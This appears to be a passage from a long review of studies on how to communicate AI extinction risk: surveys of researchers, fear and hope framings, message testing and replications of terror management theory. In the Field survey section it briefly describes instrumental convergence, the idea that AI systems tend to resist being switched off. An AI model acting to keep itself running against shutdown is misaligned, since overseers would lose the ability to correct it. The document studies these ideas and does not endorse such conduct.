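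When Gates and Burns published the results, several readers objected that researchers may have preferred the posts because they left out the disputed claim. This would be acceptance by omission, in which an audience agrees with a text because it leaves out the point they dispute. A researcher who is sure that testing will catch every dangerous system can agree with all of Steinhardt's assigned posts without becoming less sure of that.

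Ratings of how much readers liked a text cannot show whether it changed their view of the danger, because they measure only an opinion of the text. A clear article about a faster training method might have been rated highest without affecting anyone's view of the danger. Ratings of agreement cannot show this either, because people agree most readily with texts that match what they already think, and such texts can do little to change their views.

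Gates's own talk is some evidence against the objection. It came second even though it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout, so researchers will evidently listen to the disputed claim in some forms. However, in the talk Gates reported what the researchers' own colleagues had said and discussed their objections, and participants knew that Gates was running the study.

Some defended the omission on the ground that a researcher who starts thinking about an uncontroversial version of the problem may arrive at the worrying conclusion months later. Others guessed that most researchers would read Steinhardt and carry on exactly as before. Neither side had data. (Whether it is honest to leave out the claim on purpose is a separate question.)

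The pilot also did not separate reactions to a text from reactions to its author. Steinhardt is a machine-learning professor and Carlsmith is a philosopher, so a complaint that a text is "speculative" could be a reaction to its argument, its style or its author.

### An experiment that could separate author from content

Suppose a machine-learning professor and a philosopher co-write an article about why advanced AI may be hard to control. They write two versions of equal length and similar style. One says that AI systems will behave in ways their makers do not expect, and the other also argues that people could permanently lose control and die out. Both writers endorse every sentence, so experimenters can put either name on either version without inventing an author. The experimenters randomly assign researchers to the four combinations of name and version, give a control group an article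 on an unrelated technical subject, and then ask everyone to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

The results might look like these invented ones, where the control group's average estimate is 5%:

| Named author | Claim about extinction | Liking (1–7) | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | Left out | 5.8 | 5% |
| Professor | Included | 5.0 | 9% |
| Philosopher | Left out | 5.0 | 5% |
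| Philosopher | Included | 4.2 | 7% |

Here the best-liked article doesn't change anyone's estimate, while the least-liked one raises estimates by two points. Adding the professor's name raises liking by 0.8 points for either version, but it makes the article more persuasive only when the disputed claim is included. If the shorter claim prompts people to think, the estimates in its two rows should rise when the experimenters ask again six months later. The experimenters could also offer every participant a paid hour with either a safety paper or another technical paper, and count how many choose the safety paper.

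A pilot with 28 people is far too small for this. An 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.3 standard deviations between the two contents, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4 × 7.84 / 0.3² ≈ 350 people across the four groups. The same 350 are enough to compare the two authors, since each participant counts in both comparisons. Testing whether the claim works better under the professor's name takes about four times as many people, or 1,400, if the two effects differ by 0.3 standard deviations. At a 10% response rate, that means about 14,000 invitations, plus more for the control group. Several pairs of articles would be better than one, for the reason already given about emphasis experiments.

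### Whether familiarity with safety research makes people worry

Researchers may also be sceptical because they have never encountered the arguments. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning. He emailed about 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

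Field asked how well they knew four ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the general form of the shutdown argument: systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI as it becomes more capable than its supervisors. Some 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and 58% had at most heard of scalable oversight. (Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it fairly well or better.)

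People who knew AI safety ideas were less likely to think of AI as a controllable tool. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlations only modestly support this. Even the largest, between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that an AI can simply be switched off, was −0.30, so one accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. Familiarity was almost unrelated to agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, a statement 77% endorsed. However, that statement is easy to accept. In the same sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

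The correlations also don't show that learning the ideas changes anyone's mind. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and people who expect very capable AI soon may be both more worried and more curious. The safety researchers alone could produce much of the pattern. They rejected the off-switch statement more strongly than the others, by about 1.2 standard deviations. If they also knew instrumental convergence better by two standard deviations, the whole sample would have a correlation of about −(0.09 × 0.91 × 1.2 × 2), or −0.2, even if knowledge had no relation to belief within each group.

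Two other findings count against the idea that unfamiliarity explains most of the doubt. In Gates's interviews, 30 people who had never heard of AI alignment called the alignment argument valid when they heard it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in a much larger 2023 survey, researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the whole sample.

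In a small test of persuasion, Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts: an excerpt from Russell's essay, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor very advanced AI. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but none of the texts had a statistically significant effect on their beliefs.

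Field attributes this to settled worldviews. The small sample explains it equally well, because only 87 people got past the readings, or about 22 per text. In a simple comparison of two groups that size, the averages would have to differ by about a full point on the five-point scale for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Field also asked for people's views before they read, which makes effects easier to detect, but the study could still have missed a modest one.

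### What larger surveys found in 2023 and 2024

The best-known measure of expert concern is a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading venues. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Kestin and Soares report that in one version of the question, which 1,321 people answered, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so a minority with high estimates raised the average. Respondents broadly agreed that research on reducing AI risks deserved higher priority but disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better.

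Some researchers object to the questions used in surveys about AI risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who declined to take part in the survey and thinks its questions focus on how much to worry instead of on careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven took part and regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism.

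Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in the *FAQ* that even rough guesses disprove the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. She also argues that worried people were not heavily overrepresented in the sample. The invitation did not mention risk, about 15% of those contacted took part, and roughly 95% of those who began answering finished. This is a good defence against accusations of bias, but it does not make the 5% a reliable forecast, and Grace does not claim that it does.

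A survey from June and July 2024 seems to point the other way. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 researchers, 3,718 of whom answered in their own words when asked what one thing most worried them about AI.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
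| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology. But a researcher who puts extinction at 5% and harmful misinformation at 95% might well name misinformation and would fit both surveys, because the 2024 question measured salience and the 2023 questions measured belief. The low figure still matters to anyone addressing researchers, because a talk that opens with extinction starts with a subject few of them would have put first.

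Other answers from 2024 suggest that alarm was not widespread. Only 9% of respondents thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and those who did were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Of those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. So expecting very capable AI may be nearly necessary for concern, as Gates found, but it is far from sufficient.

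The survey's low response rate is a weakness. The final sample was about 4% of the 99,516 people invited, and O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose to answer may differ from other researchers.

### Signs of a change in 2026

Gates's script for the 2022 interviews used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as its example of surprising progress. By September 2026, some prominent researchers were saying the danger was close. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

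*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists other estimates from that month. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a period, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The estimates have different time limits and conditions, so averaging them would be meaningless. They also come from people who chose to speak publicly, several of whom work on safety.

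*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, researchers had disagreed about whether slower progress would be better. The two results suggest a shift towards caution, but the surveys used different questions. Researchers may also want to slow down because they worry about misuse or job losses, which were more common concerns than extinction in 2024.

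## Catastrophe told with fear, hope and vivid stories

The machine-learning researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot disliked introductions that dwelt on existential risk or fear. Campaigners who address the general public also have to decide how frightening to be. They can describe the same catastrophe in an alarming or hopeful tone, and with statistics or one person's story. Only a few experiments have tested these choices for AI, but psychologists have studied frightening messages about health since the 1950s.

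### How a frightening message is supposed to work

A fear appeal is a message that tries to get people to follow advice by describing the harm that will come to them if they don't. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication scholar Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when fear appeals succeed.

A man reading a leaflet about tetanus judges the threat, which depends on how bad tetanus is and how likely he is to catch it. He also judges what psychologists call efficacy, which here means whether a vaccine would protect him and whether he could get one. If he thinks the threat is serious and the remedy works, he controls the danger by getting vaccinated. If he is frightened but sees no remedy, he controls his fear instead by rejecting the message, perhaps by deciding that doctors always exaggerate.

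Individuals can't protect themselves from a superintelligent AI as they can from a disease by getting vaccinated. To act on her fear, a voter would have to believe both that a law could reduce the danger and that politicians would listen to people like her. A leaflet could easily convince her that the law would help but leave her feeling that she can do nothing to get it passed.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on fear appeals covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, people who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than the comparison groups, a modest effect. In a random pair with one person from each group, the one who saw the more frightening message would score higher about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

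| Comparison | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fear appeal that assures people the remedy works or is within their power | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Fear appeal with no such assurance | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Fear appeal for something people do once | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Fear appeal for something people must keep doing | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Very frightening message against a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

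Messages with an assurance about the remedy had about twice the effect of those without one, though both worked on average. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. *Threatening communication*, a stricter re-analysis, included only the six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did. In those experiments, however, the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high.

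The six experiments are few, but they have the better design for this question. In the larger analysis, the messages with and without an assurance mostly came from different studies, which also differed in topic and audience. Both analyses support including a remedy, but their results differ on whether a frightening message without one has a weaker effect on behaviour or none.

It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to AI. More than four-fifths of the samples concerned health, where a person can often remove much of the danger alone, such as by giving up smoking. Only 13 samples concerned the environment or society, and their average effect was 0.24, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.45. The last row of the table suggests that making a text more and more terrifying has no added benefit, but that comparison used only 21 samples, and its interval includes both a moderate benefit and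 a moderate harm.

Extinction messages might have a special difficulty because people avoid thinking about death. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) lists this avoidance among the reasons such messages have failed to mobilise the public, and contrasts them with messages about nearer harms. The health studies give this idea slight support. When researchers measured the outcome on the same day, messages that used the word "death" had an average effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that did not. Measurements taken more than two weeks later were too imprecise to show a difference. Messages that mention death also tend to cover different subjects from those that don't, so the word itself may not explain the smaller effect.

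There is less evidence about behaviour than about attitudes. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals influenced attitudes more than intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people had a tetanus vaccination.

### Fear, hope and a mixture of the two

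Johanna Roniger ran the most direct test of these framings for AI for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse by bad actors or by getting out of control. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

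| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three articles, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Fear article had the strongest effect |
| Plans to read about AI risks or discuss them | Slightly stronger than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

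Participants rated the risk from 1 ("extremely low") to 7 ("extremely high"). In the control group 2% chose 7, compared with 9% of those who read the fear article, which was entirely about the danger. If the groups were equal in size, that is about six people and 27 people. The share who chose 1 was a third as large in the fear group as in the control group. Readers found the fear article less credible, which reduced its effect on perceived risk.

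The regulation question was about an agency that would work the way the Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. Average support was highest among readers of the hope article, but the differences between the three articles were small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim, made in an automated summary posted under Roniger's results, that hope creates greater support for regulation.

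In Roniger's analysis of why people supported regulation, readers who felt more fear supported it more. Readers of the hope article had other reasons to support it. They thought regulation would be more effective, and they found the article more credible. This fits Witte's theory, because the hope article told people about remedies. It also means that comparing the fear and hope articles is partly comparing a text without remedies to one with them.

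Under Witte's theory, the mixed article should have done best because it presented both a threat and a way to deal with it, but it did not rank first on any outcome. However, the experiment could have missed a real advantage. With 300 people in each group, it had roughly a three-in-four chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, the gap Tannenbaum and colleagues found between messages with and without an assurance about the remedy.

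Hope seems to have reduced support for a pause. Readers who felt afraid were more likely to support one, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to. Someone who has just read that experts are making progress has less reason to want everything to stop. A campaigner who wants a pause may therefore need a different article from one who wants a regulator. However, Roniger could randomly assign articles but not feelings, so readers who already wanted a pause may have felt more afraid while reading the same text, which would produce the same pattern.

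Roniger acknowledges other weaknesses. It was her first study of this kind, and she had trouble choosing between statistical methods. She also tested too many things without firm hypotheses, which makes chance findings more likely. A reader from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks, pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so the fear article may have led to the highest perceived risk because it explained the danger more clearly.

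In a reply to such comments, Roniger noted that Republicans already saw more risk than others but were less supportive of regulation. A more frightening article may therefore not address what keeps them from supporting it.

### Human-sounding language

Some critics worry that writing about AI as if it were alive causes needless fear. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this idea on 815 American residents. They took neutral articles about language models and recommendation systems and prepared two versions of each. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no effect on readers' views, including on whether people might lose control of AI.

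In a separate condition, 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared the power AI might soon have with that of nuclear weapons. Their views changed substantially. A single reading session can evidently change opinions, which makes the lack of an effect from human-sounding language more informative. Hou and colleagues tested only immediate reactions, so years of reading that AI "thinks" and "wants" might still influence opinions.

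### One victim or thousands

A story can also frighten people by giving them somebody to care about. Psychologists have found that people often respond more strongly to one person in need than to statistics about many. Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, tested whether this applies to AI. They wrote stories about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. In the study, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story and reported their concern about AI risks before and after.

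Concern rose after every kind of story, and it rose more after stories about an individual. The post's main text attributes the larger rise to vividness, because readers rated the individual stories as more vivid. But a figure caption in one version of the post describes the individual stories as less vivid.

Ward and colleagues coded individual stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2. The effect on concern of moving from 1 to 2 was −0.06, so the statistical stories left people less concerned. The part of this effect that ran through vividness was −0.04, which is the difference in vividness between statistical and individual stories multiplied by the effect of vividness on concern. If vividness makes people more concerned, that difference must be negative, meaning the statistical stories were less vivid. The caption could be correct only if vividness made people less concerned, which would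 contradict the advice in the post's title.

The advantage of the individual stories was small. A p-value of 0.016 with 1,794 participants implies a difference of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. Every participant read a story about AI harm, so the study cannot show how much concern would have risen from answering the same questions twice without reading one.

None of the four subjects was loss of control or extinction, where a writer has no real victims to describe. Ward and colleagues recognise this difficulty, and note that the most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one set in a hypothetical future. An invented victim can apparently hold a reader's attention, though the story may have done well because nerve gas is a familiar horror.

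The post also suggests better ways to explain advanced AI. It advises against the example of an AI asked to copy a strawberry cell by cell, which is hard to see as dangerous. It recommends a scenario in which AI systems do paid work and use the money to rent more computers, until they number in the billions. That scenario is easier to picture, but the experiment tested neither example, and neither has an individual victim.

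### Two studies that asked before and after

*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes an Existential Risk Observatory study on the effect of real media items. Alexia Georgiadis had 500 American and Dutch participants from an online panel read an article or watch a video, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warning or a short explainer from *Vox*. Their average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

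Georgiadis's study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from participants who wanted to be helpful or had the subject fresh in their minds. If another 500 people had watched a video about asteroids and then raised their AI estimates by two points, the warning would account for only 4.8 of the 6.8 points. Roniger's experiment makes it likely that the warning caused part of the rise, since her fear article raised perceived risk above that of a control group.

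The study's other measure is weaker because it can count random changes as an effect. Participants listed events that might cause human extinction, and Georgiadis counted someone as more aware if AI appeared for the first time or moved up the list. People who moved AI down the list counted as showing no effect. *Paper Summary* gives an average of 40% more aware across the ten surveys, with a range from 26% to 64%. If the media items did nothing and 40% of people rearranged their lists at random, half moving AI up and half moving it down, the study would still report that 20% had become more aware.

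Estimates rose by 4.8 points more after videos than after articles. The videos also featured famous people, including Elon Musk, so the difference may have little to do with the video format. Georgiadis did not measure how long the effects lasted.

Kestin and Soares surveyed a very different audience at their Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues. The average estimate rose by six points, close to the Observatory's rise, but it started from 50.5%.

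The audience that came to hear about Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was unusual. Before he spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That left little room for an increase, and the figure afterwards was 96%. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%, which suggests that such an event can strengthen sympathisers' views. These results provide little evidence about people who would never attend. They might be harder to persuade, or easier, because they have heard fewer of the arguments.

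Self-selection continued during the event, as forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the people who stayed would look more persuaded than the full audience.

Kestin and Soares found that newcomers raised their estimates most, but they asked people only after the event how much they had already known about the subject. Someone who found the arguments new and alarming may decide that he had known very little, while someone who was unimpressed may say that she had heard it all before. This would create a link between unfamiliarity and persuasion even if both had arrived with the same knowledge. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

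### What a frightening climate message did to effort

None of these AI studies measured anything that required effort from participants, but a much larger experiment on climate change did. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 approaches on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One group read a "doom and gloom" message that melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors to come. A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

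The frightening message increased people's willingness to share a climate tip on social media by 12.1%, more than any other approach. Participants could then do a dull task to have real trees planted. The task was to search pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit, and the researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight. People who had read the frightening message earned fewer trees than the control group.

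Fear may have made planting a few trees seem pointless, as Witte's theory would suggest for a message with no remedy. A simpler possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, since the approaches that reduced planting were the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time people spent, five approaches increased planting. The frightening message was not one of them, so time may not fully explain its effect.

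The message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such backfire in their studies, which were mostly about health. Health messages usually recommend something that benefits the person who does it, whereas a carbon tax imposes a cost on people who may doubt the problem exists. Strict rules for AI resemble the carbon tax in this respect. A frightening article could raise support among readers who already take the danger seriously and lower it among those who don't. Averages across all readers, such as those Roniger reported for regulation, would hide this difference.

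Two gentler approaches raised support for policy more. Asking people to write a letter to a child, who would read it as an adult in about 2055, produced the largest average gain, 2.6 points on a 100-point scale. It raised support at nearly every level of belief in climate change. A text describing successful collective action, such as the protection of the ozone layer, raised support among people with modest to high belief. It gave readers a reason to think that ordinary people can get governments to act, which frightened readers often lack.

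In a linked forecasting study, neither academics nor members of the public accurately predicted how the approaches would affect planting. A later tournament, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found that giving people feedback on their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although major environmental organisations recommend it.

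## Extinction compared with jobs, children and other present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with harms that people can picture in their own lives, such as losing a job or having a child who grows attached to a chatbot, rather than with catastrophe. They tested this idea in a MaxDiff survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages of similar length on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

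| Theme | Overall result | Groups that responded well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high, with little difference between its three messages | People aged 65 and over, women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters, the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often picked as least compelling | People aged 35 to 44 |
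| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain why jobs came first and existential risk last. Wording is a bigger concern, because each theme had only three messages and a single sentence can decide where a theme ranks. One mental-health message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered its theme's average. Without it the average was zero, which means people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst.

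According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. In the detailed results, however, it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth among the youngest adults.

The jobs messages may also be less useful to a campaign than their first-place ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own job to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone with that view could find the jobs message the most compelling and respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

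Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They all treat extinction as a real danger, so they had no motive to make it look unimportant. But Seismic had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes after a survey in June 2025, and people who expect a theme to persuade may write better messages for it. Another team could check this by writing its own messages on the same six themes.

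### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. They also remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect), which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has experienced one.

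The survey measured none of these. A direct test could compare respondents who estimate compound growth well with those who estimate it badly, or ask respondents how personally relevant each message felt. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they took the theories about death and self-reference from research on other subjects and have no experimental evidence that these theories apply to AI.

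Some of their results fit the explanations poorly. If people avoided reminders of death, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have done badly too, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. Focus-group members also kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides news reports had linked to chatbots. Those deaths seem to have made the danger to children more compelling.

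A poor grasp of exponential growth might make extinction seem remote, but it should make mass unemployment seem remote too, yet jobs ranked first. The self-reference effect explains why jobs appealed to workers, but it explains less well why people without children ranked the children theme second, or why jobs did so well among people over 65, many of whom have retired. Perhaps people respond to harms they can imagine happening to someone they care about.

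Trippenbach and colleagues discuss one counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though nobody had lived through a full nuclear war. They reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it implies that the obstacle is unfamiliarity and that people will face the thought of mass death when they can picture it.

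Another, simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is less likely than job losses. Someone who considers mass unemployment probable and extinction far-fetched will find the jobs message more compelling, even if they have no special aversion to thinking about death.

### Terror management theory and its replications

The claim about death rests on terror management theory, which holds that awareness of death creates anxiety and that people manage it by clinging to their culture's values and their self-esteem. In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about dental pain. After a short unrelated task, everyone rates an essay that criticises the United States. According to the theory, those who wrote about death will judge the essay's writer more harshly. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) cites a review of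 277 experiments that found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and responses of this kind.

*Many Labs 4* describes an attempt by 21 American laboratories, with more than 2,200 participants, to repeat the essay experiment. About half the laboratories followed detailed advice from experts on the theory, and the rest designed their own version from the published description. Neither group found the effect. According to *Crisis conformity as affiliation defense under mortality salience*, supporters of the theory replied that the first analysis of these data ran a high risk of missing a real effect. The laboratories also collected the data around the 2016 presidential election, when at least one of the original researchers would not have run the study.

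Treger and colleagues had no more success in five experiments. In one, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending, which is close to what readers of an AI extinction message are asked to imagine. Their later answers did not differ significantly from those of 41 people who had written about dental pain. But with groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

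Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, reviewed more than 600 studies of terror management theory. They concluded that some reflect real effects but that many of the findings may be spurious, and they advised anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18, about half the earlier average. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) reanalysed their data and reached a harsher conclusion. After correcting for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish only significant results, it estimates that 11% of all experiments on the theory would come out significant, with a plausible range from 5% to 21%. Since 5% would do so by chance if there were no effect, the published studies cannot rule out that nearly all their positive findings are false, except for 15 results that are too strong to be due to chance but may still contain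 errors.

Even if the theory is correct, it mainly predicts that people who think about death will defend their culture, not that they will refuse to listen to a warning. Two other experiments bear more directly on avoidance. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had more than 3,400 people in 11 countries write about death or dental pain and then do word puzzles such as "COFF_ _", which can be completed as "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words, especially when they did the puzzle straight away. If people automatically pushed thoughts of death aside, the effect should have been weakest then.

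*The impact of death priming on climate change denial* (Gerber and Anaki, 2024) found, in a preliminary study of 219 people, that a reminder of death immediately reduced denial of climate change. An aversion to thinking about death should have increased denial.

The researchers told participants in these experiments to think about death, but someone reading the news can skip an article about extinction. A word puzzle would not detect that kind of avoidance. The better evidence for it is still the weaker same-day effect of health messages that mention death, although those messages also covered different subjects.

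### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues think messages about extinction attract too little attention. Other critics hold the distraction hypothesis, that these messages attract too much attention and draw concern away from the damage AI is already doing.

In 2023 the headline of a *Nature* editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that the editors had failed to consider what would happen if they were wrong. That is a reason to keep discussing extinction, but it doesn't address whether the discussion distracts from present harms, as the editors feared.

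The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023). They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management systems, and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, AI companies use reports about imaginary dangers to steer regulators away from these problems. Their example is a set of voluntary promises that companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023. Hanna and Bender call the promises toothless and say they hinted at apocalyptic threats instead of emphasizing real ones. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports that Bender made a similar argument to the BBC in May 2026, saying that the companies' warnings distract from environmental destruction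 and the exploitation of workers.

The hypothesis can apply to what the public worries about or to what governments do. Hanna and Bender are at least as concerned with governments, and a survey experiment cannot test that part of their case. The evidence from late 2023 is mixed. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and jobs as well as catastrophic dangers. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk concerned extreme dangers. The organisers said other international and national bodies were better placed to handle the remaining risks.

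### What extinction headlines changed

The effect on ordinary people is easier to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions. One read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within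 ten years, and how significant they would be.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they also give p-values corrected for the number of tests. The table compares people who read the headlines about existential risk with the control group.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | p-value | Corrected p-value |
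|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | below 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 | below 0.005 |
| | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
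| | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | below 0.005 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale. That is about 7% of the scale's range, a modest but real change for five headlines. The question was slightly muddled, because it asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone but probably won't has no obvious answer. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

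Most of the results for immediate harms are evidence against the distraction hypothesis. In the first experiment, reading about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing everyday harm, perhaps because a frightening story about one danger makes the whole technology look worse. The evidence for this effect on perceived capability was weaker in the third experiment.

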